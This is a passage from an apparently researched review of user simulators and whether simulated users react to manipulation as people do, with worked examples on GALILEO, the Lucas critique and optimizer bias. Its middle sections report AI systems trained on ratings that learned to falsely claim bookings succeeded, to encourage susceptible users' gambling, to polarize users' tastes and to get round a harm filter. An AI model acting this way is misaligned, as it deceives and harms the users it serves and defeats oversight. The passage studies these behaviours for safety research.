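At a height of 47.5, the push is 1 and the ball moves to about 48.5. At a height of 32.5, the push is 2 and the ball moves to about 34.5. In the log, stronger pushes therefore occur with lower heights, even though every push raises the ball.

The controller's rule implies that *y* = 62.5 − 15*a*. Substituting this into *y* + *a* gives 62.5 − 14*a*, so a model can predict the next height in the log equally well with either formula. But if someone pushed one unit harder at the same height, the ball would rise by 1 under *y* + *a* and fall by 14 under 62.5 − 14*a*. The log contains many heights and many pushes, but only one push for each height, so this too is a failure of coverage.

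In the actual example, the controller also varies its pushes slightly at random. This variation could reveal the right formula, but getting such small departures right does little to reduce the average error that a model is trained to minimize. Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary fitted model learned the wrong direction.

They found the same mistake in data from a food-delivery platform. The platform pays couriers an extra allowance per order at certain times of day, and its experts raise the allowance when couriers are scarce, so high allowances coincide with low supply in the log. In almost all of the six cities studied, an ordinary fitted model predicted that paying couriers more would reduce the number of orders they took. Under such a model, the best policy is to cancel all the allowances.

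### Training a model against its worst case

Chen and colleagues' remedy, GALILEO, trains the model to do well under the policy that would expose its errors most. Ideally, it would find the model *M* that solves

min<sub>*M*</sub> max<sub>β</sub> *E*<sub>log</sub>[*w*<sub>β</sub>(*s*, *a*) × error of *M* at (*s*, *a*)].

Here, β is an imaginary policy, *E*<sub>log</sub>[…] is an average over the log, and *w*<sub>β</sub>(*s*, *a*) is how often β would produce that situation and action, divided by how often the logging policy did. This weight is the same kind of probability ratio as in the bound. In the ball example, an adversarial policy would push in unusual ways, so the few logged pushes that depart from the controller's rule would get more weight.

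Finding the worst policy exactly would require new data, so GALILEO approximates its effect. It trains a copy of the logging policy and runs it against the model. One discriminator compares the resulting situations, actions and outcomes with logged ones, while another compares only the situations and actions. The difference between their outputs isolates errors in the predicted outcomes. GALILEO then gives more weight to logged records where the model's outcomes look unrealistic, retrains the model and repeats.

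The researchers tested this on artificial tasks like the ball example and varied how much the logged actions departed from the controller's rule. The table shows the error in predicting the effects of actions across the whole range.

| Random variation in logged actions | Ordinary fitting | GALILEO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 either way, every time | 5.15 | 5.17 |
| Up to 0.2 either way, 5% of the time | 14.25 | 5.01 |
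| Up to 0.05 either way, 5% of the time | 37.50 | 6.17 |

Ordinary fitting does as well as GALILEO when there is plenty of random variation, but GALILEO's error is about a sixth as large when there is very little. The true effect in these tasks is linear, so a model that learns the slope from small variations can correctly predict the effects of large ones, but people's responses to pressure may not be linear.

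On the food-delivery platform, GALILEO predicted in all six cities that higher allowances would increase supply. Chen and colleagues used its predictions to choose new allowances and tested these against the experts' policy for 14 days. The share of orders that couriers accepted within five minutes rose by between 0.14 and 1.63 percentage points more than under the experts' policy. Each city had only two areas, one for each policy, so other differences between the areas could explain some of the smaller gains. But the contrast with a model that recommended canceling the allowances is convincing evidence that the reweighting helped.

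The theory behind GALILEO still assumes coverage, meaning that the logging policy has some chance of taking every action in every situation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real data might not satisfy this, so they keep the copied policy from becoming too predictable and add a little noise to the discriminators' inputs. These steps avoid dividing by zero, but they don't add observations of how people respond to a new action, and reweighting the existing records can't supply them. The method also assumes that the log contains all the relevant facts about each situation, so it couldn't correct for an unrecorded intention to leave.

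### When users learn what to expect

The ratio bound also assumes that people respond to a given action in a given situation in the same way under the old and new policies. They may not, because people learn what to expect from a policy. Suppose 60% of customers buy after their first pressure message, but then some of them notice that the "last pair" is still on sale a week later. If each message reduces a customer's chance of buying after the next by a tenth, the rate falls to 54% for the second message and 23% for the tenth. The average over ten messages is 39%, slightly below the 40% who buy after an ordinary message, even though a test of only the first message would have found a gain of 20 points.

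The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) about the statistical models that governments used to choose economic policies. He argued that a model's ability to forecast the next few quarters was unrelated to its ability to predict the effects of a new policy. Many economists had trusted the models' predictions about new policies because their short-term forecasts were good. But a model summarizes how people make decisions, and those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, which changes the relationships the model was fitted to.

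One of his examples concerns inflation and output. Sellers know the price of their own product but learn about the general price level only later. If prices rise faster than expected, each seller mistakes part of the increase for higher demand for that product and produces more. In simplified form,

extra output = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years and sellers expect it to continue. In a year with 5% inflation, output rises by 3*k*. A statistician who looked at such years would conclude that inflation increases output. But if the government holds inflation at 5%, sellers come to expect 5%, and the extra output disappears.

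The number *k* can also change, because it depends on how much of the variation in a seller's price usually comes from demand for that product rather than from general inflation. If general inflation becomes more erratic, sellers learn to treat a higher price as weaker evidence of demand for their product, and *k* falls. Similarly, customers may learn to ignore stock warnings if most are false.

In Lucas's notation, the usual models had the form

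*y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *F*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, θ, ε<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *y* describes the economy, *x* the government's actions, ε random shocks and θ people's behavior. Economists estimated θ from past data and held it fixed while they tried out new policies. Lucas replaced it with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that the government follows. A log from a single rule provides an estimate of θ at one value of λ but no information about how θ changes with λ.

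Part of this problem is that the log covers some situations poorly. If the situation *s* includes all of a customer's past visits, a customer who has seen nine pressure messages is in a different situation from one who has seen none. A log with pressure messages in 1 of every 1,000 sessions would contain almost no customers who had seen nine. But customers also learn from friends, reviews and the news, which the log doesn't record. The framework of Tennenholtz and colleagues can't account for this, because it assumes that a user's response depends only on the conversation so far.

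How much this matters depends on the system. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has far more chances to learn how it behaves than someone who buys running shoes from a shop once a year. People can also adapt immediately. Lucas mentions that when the government announces that an income tax increase is temporary, people change how they spend their remaining income at once because they expect to pay less tax later.

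Lucas thought that economists could estimate the effects of a new rule if people understood it and the economists knew what they understood. He saw no hope of doing this for improvised and unannounced policies, and he concluded that governments should take citizens "into their confidence". A shop that relies on false stock warnings can hardly tell customers that they are false, since the warnings would stop working.

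### What an optimizer does with the simulator's errors

Developers often use a simulator to search for a better policy, which makes its errors more harmful. An optimizer (a program that tries many actions and keeps the one with the highest simulated reward) tends to pick actions whose rewards the simulator overestimates.

Suppose the shop wants to win back customers who are about to leave and has 100 new messages, none of them in the log. Each message would actually persuade 10% of these customers to buy, or 0.10 sales per customer. The simulator's estimates for these messages are correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05.

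But the optimizer picks the message with the highest simulated sales. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning message appears to earn about

0.10 + 2.51 × 0.05 = 0.225.

The developer expects the winning message to more than double sales to these customers, but it is no better than the other 99. Searching through more messages widens the gap between expected and actual sales.

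| Messages tried | Apparent sales from the best one | True sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.177 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.10 |

The optimizer can also make the shop worse off. Suppose the log contains many discount offers, which persuade 15% of these customers, and the simulator predicts this correctly. The simulator will almost certainly overestimate at least one of the 100 new messages enough to put it above 15%. The shop will then replace a message that persuades 15% of these customers with one that persuades 10%, and lose a third of these sales. Because the simulator is accurate about logged actions and noisy about new ones, the optimizer tends to choose actions that aren't in the log.

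Overestimates are also easier to discover and correct than underestimates. If the shop adopts an overrated message, it will soon see the real sales figures and can correct the mistake. It may never discover that another message was underrated, because no customer will receive it.

Chen and colleagues saw a severe case of this with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. They trained models of the robot's movements on data from a mediocre policy, then used each model to search for a better one. Every policy they found left the robot standing still or moving backward, even though they limited the search to between 10 and 40 steps. One of the models, GALILEO, had six times as much error on data from an expert policy as on its training data, and the other models did worse.

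Testing the winning message on another simulator would remove the illusion if the two simulators' errors were independent. The second simulator's errors would then have played no part in choosing the message, so its estimate would be 0.10 on average. But simulators often share errors, as the three flight-booking ones did.

A developer can also penalize unfamiliar actions, as the Virtual Taobao researchers did, at the cost of ruling out some good new ideas.

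### What can justify a prediction beyond the log?

These arguments limit what a log can establish by itself. A simulator's developer may also have good reasons to expect certain responses to new actions. Such predictions can succeed, but each relies on some assumption in place of the missing data. For example, Meshi and colleagues built simulators only from conversations with a helpful assistant, and these simulators became more frustrated with an unhelpful one, as people did.

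The simplest assumption is that people respond similarly to similar actions. Suppose neither the real nor the simulated compliance rate changes by more than *L* when a message moves one step on a scale of pushiness. If *d* is the number of steps between a new message and a logged one, then

error for the new message ≤ error for the logged message + 2*Ld*.

The factor of 2 is needed because the real and simulated rates could move in opposite directions. If *L* is 2 percentage points and the simulator is exactly right about the logged message, it can be wrong by at most 4 points one step away and 40 points ten steps away. This argument depends on the scale measuring what people respond to, and on responses not changing suddenly, as they might if a customer who tolerates several reminders leaves at the next one.

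Sometimes the shop has a more specific reason to expect the same response. The log may contain honest notices that only one pair is left. Customers who can't check the stock should respond to a false notice as they would to an honest one, at least the first time. The log could then provide evidence about how customers respond to deception, even if the old assistant never lied. But the shop has to assume that customers can't tell the difference, and that it sent the honest notices in situations comparable to those in which it would send false ones. Shoes that have almost sold out are probably popular, so some of the purchases after an honest notice may be due to the shoes' popularity rather than the notice.

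Theory can also be used to predict responses that the logs don't show. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* responds to Lucas by letting people's expectations change with each simulated policy, as economic theory predicts. It applies this method to two existing models of the American economy to simulate different rates of money growth. The method depends on the assumption that people form their expectations rationally. For the shop, this would mean that customers know how often its stock warnings are false and discount them accordingly. A simulator built on that assumption would predict that systematic lying gains the shop little, so it couldn't be used to find out whether lying works.

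A simulator based on a language model has another advantage. Its training text includes many accounts of how people react to salespeople, advertisements and scams, so it may cover pressure messages that the shop's log lacks. This knowledge is useful. In Persson's comparison with real headline tests, language models recovered part of the effect on people even without calibration. Training on several systems may also help. Tennenholtz and colleagues' best simulator, which takes the assistant's instructions as input, closely matched customers of new assistants, though they say this approach relies on "the network's out-of-distribution generalization".

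Predictions about a new assistant rely on the network having learned patterns that still hold for that assistant. Its success with four assistants supports this for others of the same general kind. For pressure and deception, the developer also has to assume that what people write about being pressured or deceived matches what they do, and that the simulator will reproduce that behavior when it plays a customer. Matching the shop's log is no evidence for either assumption if the log contains no messages that pressure or deceive customers. The written accounts are also a biased sample, because a customer who believed a false claim and never learned it was false has no reason to write about it.

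## Do simulated users respond to manipulation as people do?

Researchers have trained recommenders and chatbots on simulated users and found that the systems learned to manipulate those users. Whether the same training would lead systems to manipulate real people depends on how realistically the simulated users react. In the best-known studies, researchers either wrote a rule to generate those reactions or prompted a language model to do so. A few newer studies directly compare simulated and human reactions to persuasion.

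### Recommenders that change their users' tastes

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earns a point for every click. A simulated user consists of three click probabilities, one for each type of source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts at 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for the other two types.

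These users change according to one rule. Each right-wing article a left-wing user sees multiplies that user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages above 1. The probability is capped at 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists don't change.

The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It first showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter of the session it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on these. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they had become more likely to click on. It did the same for right-wing users with the sides reversed, and showed centrists what they already liked.

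A short calculation shows how much this result depends on the size of the factor. Without manipulation, 30 left-wing articles earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If each right-wing article raises the click probability by 10%, seven of them bring it to the 75% limit, and the expected total is

7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks.

If each right-wing article raises it by only 2%, showing even one lowers the total to 0.1 + 29 × 0.408 = 11.93. Polarizing this user therefore increases the total in the earlier case but not in this one.

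Kasirzadeh and Evans took the direction of their rule from social media research that found seeing opposing views can increase polarization. They did not fit the rule to data on how much people's clicks change. They call their model of polarization greatly simplified, and they did not compare its simulated users with people.

Carroll and colleagues' recommender drove simulated preferences toward a single point. Their rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. At each step, a simulated user shifts toward preferences that would make the expected recommendations more enjoyable, but resists shifts that would reduce enjoyment too much as judged by current preferences. Preferences are directions on a circle, and users start near 130°. Their choices are more predictable when their preferences are near 80°, and especially near 270°.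 A recommender can score higher with predictable users, which creates an incentive to move them toward those directions.

The recommender trained for long-term engagement achieved total engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one. But judged by the users' original preferences, the items they chose scored −0.08 with the long-term recommender and 1.99 with the short-sighted one. Penalizing the long-term recommender for shifting preferences reduced its engagement to 5.28 and raised the score under original preferences to 6.21.

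Carroll and colleagues also checked whether a user model trained only on logged lists and choices would reveal the problem. The learned model estimated the manipulative recommender's value, judged by users' original preferences, at 1.28 instead of −0.08, so it understated the harm. It still ranked that recommender below the penalized one. This check used the artificial users with the known rule, not people. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setup in which the recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that they can't guarantee the same results with real users.

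### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users. A chatbot answered a simulated user, and a language model told to take the user's perspective rated the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down". They then trained the chatbot on these labels and repeated the process with new conversations.

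In one setting, the chatbot tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking. In another setting, users described problems such as gambling or drinking and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the behavior. The chatbot learned to encourage it, and in one example praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets.

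Most people who ask for help with gambling would presumably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

Some simple algebra explains why such a small share can be enough. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by *G* if the user is susceptible and lowers it by *L* otherwise. If the chatbot's estimate of the probability that this user is susceptible is *q*, the harmful reply pays when

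*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

If the chatbot can't tell users apart, *q* is 0.02, and *G* must be more than 49 times *L*. If something about the user reveals their susceptibility, *q* is close to 1 and a small gain is enough. In the main experiment, the user's profile revealed it, for instance by describing the user as gullible.

The chatbot also learned to use less obvious clues. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, it targeted users by their favorite color when that was the only difference between their profiles. When the profiles were identical and only the conversation could reveal who was susceptible, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others.

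Williams and colleagues judged these ratings plausible for a minority of users but didn't compare them with human data. They ran no experiments with people, which they say would have been very costly and possibly unethical. They cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training a model on human evaluators' judgments can teach it to mislead those evaluators. The study supports the general mechanism, but it doesn't show how people with a gambling problem rate a chatbot.

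### Real incentives and artificial reactions

Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusions do not depend entirely on how realistic their simulated users are. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it would. Showing that it can emerge requires only that some users reward a harmful tactic and that the model learns the tactic during training.

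This defense works better for some of the experiments than for others. The result on false booking confirmations requires almost no assumptions about persuasion, because a customer who can't see the error will usually be happier to hear that the flight is booked. The gambling result requires a few people who reward encouragement, which is also easy to believe. In a third setting, the chatbot advised users on whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterward. Williams and colleagues themselves call that setup unrealistic. The political recommender result depends on an effect of a certain size, as the calculation above shows.

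A skeptic would say the system has learned to exploit the simulator, as the flight-booking systems did with simulated travelers who never lost patience. A language model told to play a gullible user may reward the same kind of flattery almost every time. Real people's ratings are noisier, and a tactic that works on only a few people some of the time is harder for the system to learn.

An experiment with simulated users can show a real incentive and still be wrong about what a system would learn from people. For example, Williams and colleagues tried to prevent lying by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from making them, such as by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This tactic evaded the filter and worked with simulated users, but real customers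 might have given it a thumbs down, and the chatbot would then have had to learn a different one.

These studies are therefore good evidence that training on engagement or ratings can reward manipulation, but weak evidence about which tactics would appear, how quickly they would appear, and whether a given safeguard would work.

### Three ways to be wrong

A training method can look more dangerous than it is if simulated users yield to messages that wouldn't sway people, or safer than it is if they resist messages that would.

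The third error is that the simulated user changes its stated answer without anything like a lasting change of belief. A simulated shopper might agree with the assistant about the expensive sneakers, then ask for the cheap ones again in the next conversation. A system trained on such shoppers learns to get agreement, which may have little to do with what people later believe or buy.

Detecting these errors requires comparing how people and simulated users react to the same messages. Few such comparisons exist so far, and most concern open argument rather than deception or pressure.

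### Arguments that did or did not change someone's mind

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters mark replies that change their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one marked and one unmarked reply from the same discussion. Eight language models played the poster. Each was given the post as its own, followed by one reply, and answered whether the reply had changed its view.

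The models agreed with the posters only slightly more often than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models made different mistakes. The table shows three of them, with rates calculated from the errors that Chen and colleagues report.

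| Poster | Yielded to all replies | Yielded to replies that had failed | Resisted replies that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posters | 50% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 75% | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50% | 44% | 43% |
| GLM-4.7 | 33% | 27% | 62% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly yielded too easily, while GLM-4.7 mostly resisted too much. MiniMax-M2.5 yielded almost exactly as often as the posters, but only because its errors in both directions nearly canceled out. A test that compared only average persuasion rates would have given it a nearly perfect score.

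Even that agreement depends on the sample, which the researchers chose so that half the replies had persuaded the poster. If only 5% had, a model with MiniMax-M2.5's error rates would yield to 44% of replies.

The wording of the prompt also affects which error a model makes. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment but asked each model to predict, as an outside observer, whether the reply would change the poster's view. All eight models predicted less persuasion in this role. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had yielded to 75% of the failed replies. As an observer, it predicted success for only 17% of them, but it also missed 76% of the successful ones. Since the arguments were the same in both cases, much of the yielding came from the role. Chen and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, which would be an instance of the third error.

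The models and the posters also responded to different features of the replies. Replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post were more likely to persuade posters but less likely to persuade the models, which suggests that new ideas helped with the posters. Purely emotional replies persuaded posters 42% of the time and the models only 24% of the time on average, although there were only about 60 such replies. If that difference is real, training on simulated users could understate the danger of emotional manipulation.

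The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so a second language model may well share the errors of the first.

The models' agreement with the posters was low, but they may not have been unusually bad at this task. They had only the post to go on, and another person with the same information might also have guessed poorly. Chen and colleagues compared the models with the posters but not with other human readers. Some replies counted as failures may also have persuaded the poster after further discussion. These problems add noise, but they don't explain why the same model changed from gullible to stubborn when its role changed.

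### Belief change turn by turn

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tracked people's beliefs while GPT-5 argued with them about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid," usually for four turns. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 at the start, after each GPT-5 message and at the end. The analysis covers 255 conversations, each with a different person. In some, people spoke instead of typing, or discussed a decision in their own lives.

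People varied widely in how far they moved. A clustering algorithm divided 84 participants into a group of 44 who ended up about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average and a group of 40 who ended up about 44 points closer. The second group moved early and then drifted partway back. The algorithm would have found two groups in almost any data, and Moore and colleagues say they need more data to distinguish finer patterns. But a simulator in which everyone moved by the overall average of 23 points would miss most of this variation.

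Moore and colleagues then compared three simulated participants. The first was a language model whose prompt included its starting belief. The second also received a list of related beliefs and the connections between them. The third stored its beliefs as probabilities in a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change to one affects the others. After each message, a language model split the argument into separate claims, a formula updated the probabilities, and the language model wrote a reply that matched them.

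To test whether the simulators were too easy to persuade, the researchers replaced GPT-5 with a program that only repeated that the claim was true or that it was false. The two prompted models' belief ratings moved 7.6 and 9.8 points more with this program than with GPT-5, while the Bayesian simulator's moved 6.9 points less. In one extreme case, a prompted model's rating stayed near 3 out of 100 through GPT-5's arguments but reached 92 after the repetitions.

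These figures count movement in either direction, so they could include simulated users who moved away from the repeated claim. A second test counted only movement in the intended direction and compared the repeating program with five leading language models. The program ranked first of the six persuaders with one prompted simulator and second with the other, but last with the Bayesian one. A developer who used the prompted simulators to study persuasion could conclude that arguments persuade people little better than repetition does.

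However, no people talked to the repeating program. Repetition without reasons would presumably persuade them less than GPT-5 did, but the study doesn't show how much less. The Bayesian simulator may therefore resist repetition more than people do, and the test could not detect this.

The same simulator can be too easy to persuade on one side of an issue and too hard to persuade on the other. The simulator with the list of related beliefs started at 1 out of 100 on the claim that felons should regain the right to vote, and GPT-5 moved it to 93. When it started at 99 and GPT-5 argued against the claim, it didn't move. Across 27 claims, the average gap between matched conversations for and against a claim was 24 points for this simulator, 15 for the other prompted one and 8 for the Bayesian one. People may also be easier to persuade in one direction, so a gap of zero is not necessarily the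 right target.

The most direct comparison with people used a single claim and 76 participants. Each simulator started with a real participant's beliefs and talked to GPT-5. Averaged over final beliefs and belief change, the error was 14.3 points for the Bayesian simulator and 14.5 for both prompted ones. Moore and colleagues' human baseline used other participants who had started with similar beliefs, and its error was 15.1 points.

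All three simulators look as good as another person by this measure, including the two that repetition swayed easily. The measure also favors simulators that vary too little, because a guess near the middle is usually closer to a person's answer than another person's answer is. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal because the gaps are small and the human sample is limited.

A language-model judge found a clearer difference between the simulators. It rated the human-likeness of the Bayesian simulator's conversations at 81 out of 100, real people's at 80 and the prompted simulators' at about 64. The Bayesian simulator's belief changes looked human to the judge, but it may still react to a new tactic differently than people do.

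The two studies suggest that simulated users give too much weight to appeals to credibility, such as claims of expertise or personal experience. Among 32 of Moore and colleagues' participants, stronger appeals to credibility were associated with smaller changes in belief, and the same was true in data from 750 earlier debates. In Chen and colleagues' data, most combinations of tactics that included such appeals persuaded the models more often than they persuaded the posters. Neither study varied these appeals experimentally, so the evidence is only suggestive. If simulated users do overweight credibility, a chatbot trained on them might learn to invent credentials, which would impress people less than they impress the simulated users.

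### Average effects in experiments

Researchers have also tested whether language models can predict a message's average effect on people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 survey experiments that had involved 105,165 Americans. Across 476 effects, the correlation between the predicted and actual values was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

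This impressive result makes language models a sensible first source of predictions about untested messages. But the predicted effects were systematically too large, which a correlation does not show.

*Can AI replace human subjects?* found the same tendency when GPT-4 took the place of participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, but only 19% of the simulated confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most simulated effects were too large. Where the original experiment had found no significant effect, the simulation found one 71.6% of the time. The simulated participants might have reacted too strongly, or their answers might have varied too little, which makes small differences look significant.

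Overestimates of this kind can create an incentive that does not exist with people. In the political recommender example, showing opposing articles did not increase total clicks when each one raised the click probability by 2%. If a simulator tripled that effect to 6%, polarizing users would increase total clicks. Showing 11 right-wing articles followed by 19 left-wing ones would get about 15 clicks instead of 12.

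GPT-4 did worse on interactions, reproducing only 47% of them. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, for instance when a message works on anxious people but not on calm ones. Predicting which users a manipulative chatbot would target requires knowing these interactions.

Training models on people's individual answers can improve their predictions of human behavior. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Fine-tuning also improved predictions for experiments that were not in the training data. But the data come from social science experiments, so the improvement may not extend to long conversations with a system that adapts its tactics to the user.

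### Does the change last?

None of these comparisons shows whether simulated belief change lasts as long as people's. Chen and colleagues looked at a single reply. Moore and colleagues followed beliefs only until the end of the conversation and left durability to future research. They cite an earlier study in which conversations with a language model changed people's beliefs for weeks, so human belief change can last, at least on some topics.

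In a simulator, the developer decides how long a change in belief lasts, often without meaning to. A prompted language model stores no beliefs between conversations. If the developer starts a new conversation with the original description, the simulated user returns to its original beliefs, even if the system had thoroughly persuaded it. If the developer includes the earlier conversation in the prompt, the model may keep agreeing because the text shows that it agreed before. The Bayesian simulator stores its beliefs but updates them only in response to messages, so without further rules they would stay the same until a new message changed them.

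Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users never recover from polarization either, and this matters for whether manipulation pays. With a 10% increase per article, seven right-wing articles raised the total from 12 clicks to 17.95 because the user stayed polarized for the remaining 23 articles. If the user instead returned to the original 40% after five left-wing articles, the total would be

7 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.75 + 18 × 0.4 = 11.65 clicks,

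and the recommender would have done better to leave the user alone.

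## What evidence would support a simulator's response to manipulation?

The most direct way for the shop to learn how customers respond to false stock warnings is to send them some, but that would mean deceiving them. Harsher tactics are a bigger problem, since no researcher can urge real gamblers to keep gambling just to check whether simulated ones react the same way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) states that inducing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible.

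Researchers therefore rely on substitutes. They can run experiments in which people agree to take part and learn the truth afterward, or study what happened when a company changed its service. A developer can use either kind of data to calibrate a simulator by adjusting its responses until they match the measured ones.

### Experiments with consent and debriefing

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested interface designs that confuse or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. Participants answered questions about privacy and then read that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan, with a monthly fee after a free trial. The control group could simply accept or decline. To decline, the "mild" group had to click "Other options" and then state that they did not want to protect their data. The "aggressive" group also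 had to get through screens of text with a countdown timer. Nobody paid anything, and the researchers explained the deception at the end. Strahilevitz (2022) gives the results in slides with the same title.

| Outcome | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
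| Quit the survey | – | 1.5% | 11.1% |

A developer could calibrate a simulator on the control and mild-manipulation groups, then test whether it predicts how the aggressive-manipulation group behaves. The simulator would fail this test if its simulated users became more compliant with every screen but never got angry or quit.

A second experiment, with 3,777 people, shows that average effects can hide large differences between groups. Dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with at most a high school diploma, but only from 17.8% to 22% among college graduates. Some participants also had to say whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them said yes, which counted as accepting, but only half of those realized they had accepted. A simulator based on a language model may not reproduce such mistakes, because it processes every word and can usually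 interpret a double negative correctly.

Results on scarcity messages conflict. Luguri and Strahilevitz's message that only three trial memberships were left improved people's mood but did not raise acceptance. *SusBench* (2025) cites a study by Koh and Seah in which countdown timers and low-stock messages did increase purchases, especially among older customers. Without knowing why the results differ, the shop can't use either study to predict the effect of its own stock warnings.

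*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with a chatbot. In scenarios such as a conflict with a friend, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the chatbot had a hidden goal of steering them there, compared with 12.8% when it was neutral. Giving the manipulative chatbot a list of psychological tactics made no clear difference (41.5%). In these scenarios, 86.4% of participants considered the manipulative chatbot helpful and 87.1% the neutral one, so simulated users who always become dissatisfied when manipulated would be unrealistic here.

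Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to change participants' minds about public policy, investments or food supplements. On policy questions, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear, when the researchers told it to use such cues, and 8.8% when they gave it only the goal of changing minds. With either set of instructions, it changed more minds than static information cards did, but the two effects did not differ significantly. A simulator in which persuasion rises steadily with the number of cues would therefore conflict with these data.

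The experiments also suggest that calibration does not transfer easily between domains or countries. Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed a significant difference. Gemini also used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with people, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute to differences in how the two groups interact. If so, an unrealistic simulator can distort the chatbot's behavior as well as the user responses.

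Consent limits what such experiments can measure. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions, who may be among the easiest to harm, and their participants had nothing at stake. Having something at stake may change how people respond. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity, knowing that the money was real, and neither a chatbot's advice nor a person's changed how much they gave. But the advisers were not trying to deceive anyone, so this does not show that manipulation fails when real money is at stake. None of these experiments can be used to calibrate a simulator's response to months of pressure from a system the user trusts.

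### When a company changes its service

Records of commercial design changes can show how people reacted when their own money was at stake. In August 2015, the ticket marketplace StubHub hid its fees until checkout for a random half of several million visitors, while the other half saw full prices from the start. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2018) reports that visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to complete a purchase. They also abandoned more purchases at checkout and went back to look at other tickets more often, so a simulator should reproduce these behaviors as well as the extra sales.

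The effect was smaller for experienced users but did not disappear. This is rare evidence on how quickly people learn to resist a tactic, which a single laboratory session can't provide. To protect StubHub's business, Blake and colleagues published only relative changes in purchases, so a developer could check whether a simulator predicts a 14% increase but not whether it predicts the right purchase rate. When StubHub later hid the fees from everyone, sellers responded by listing better tickets, so a simulator that models only buyers could match the experiment and still be wrong about the full launch.

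Most changes are harder to interpret because companies don't assign them at random. According to Tech.co's *Amazon “Sabotaged” User Attempts to Cancel Prime, FTC Alleges*, Amazon Prime cancellations fell by 14% in 2017 after the company made canceling more complicated, but anything else that changed that year could have contributed. Amazon may have better data. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in its *Amended Complaint* (2023) that the company undid changes that would have reduced accidental sign-ups. Comparing sign-ups before, during and after such a change would be informative, but key figures are redacted in the public version of the complaint.

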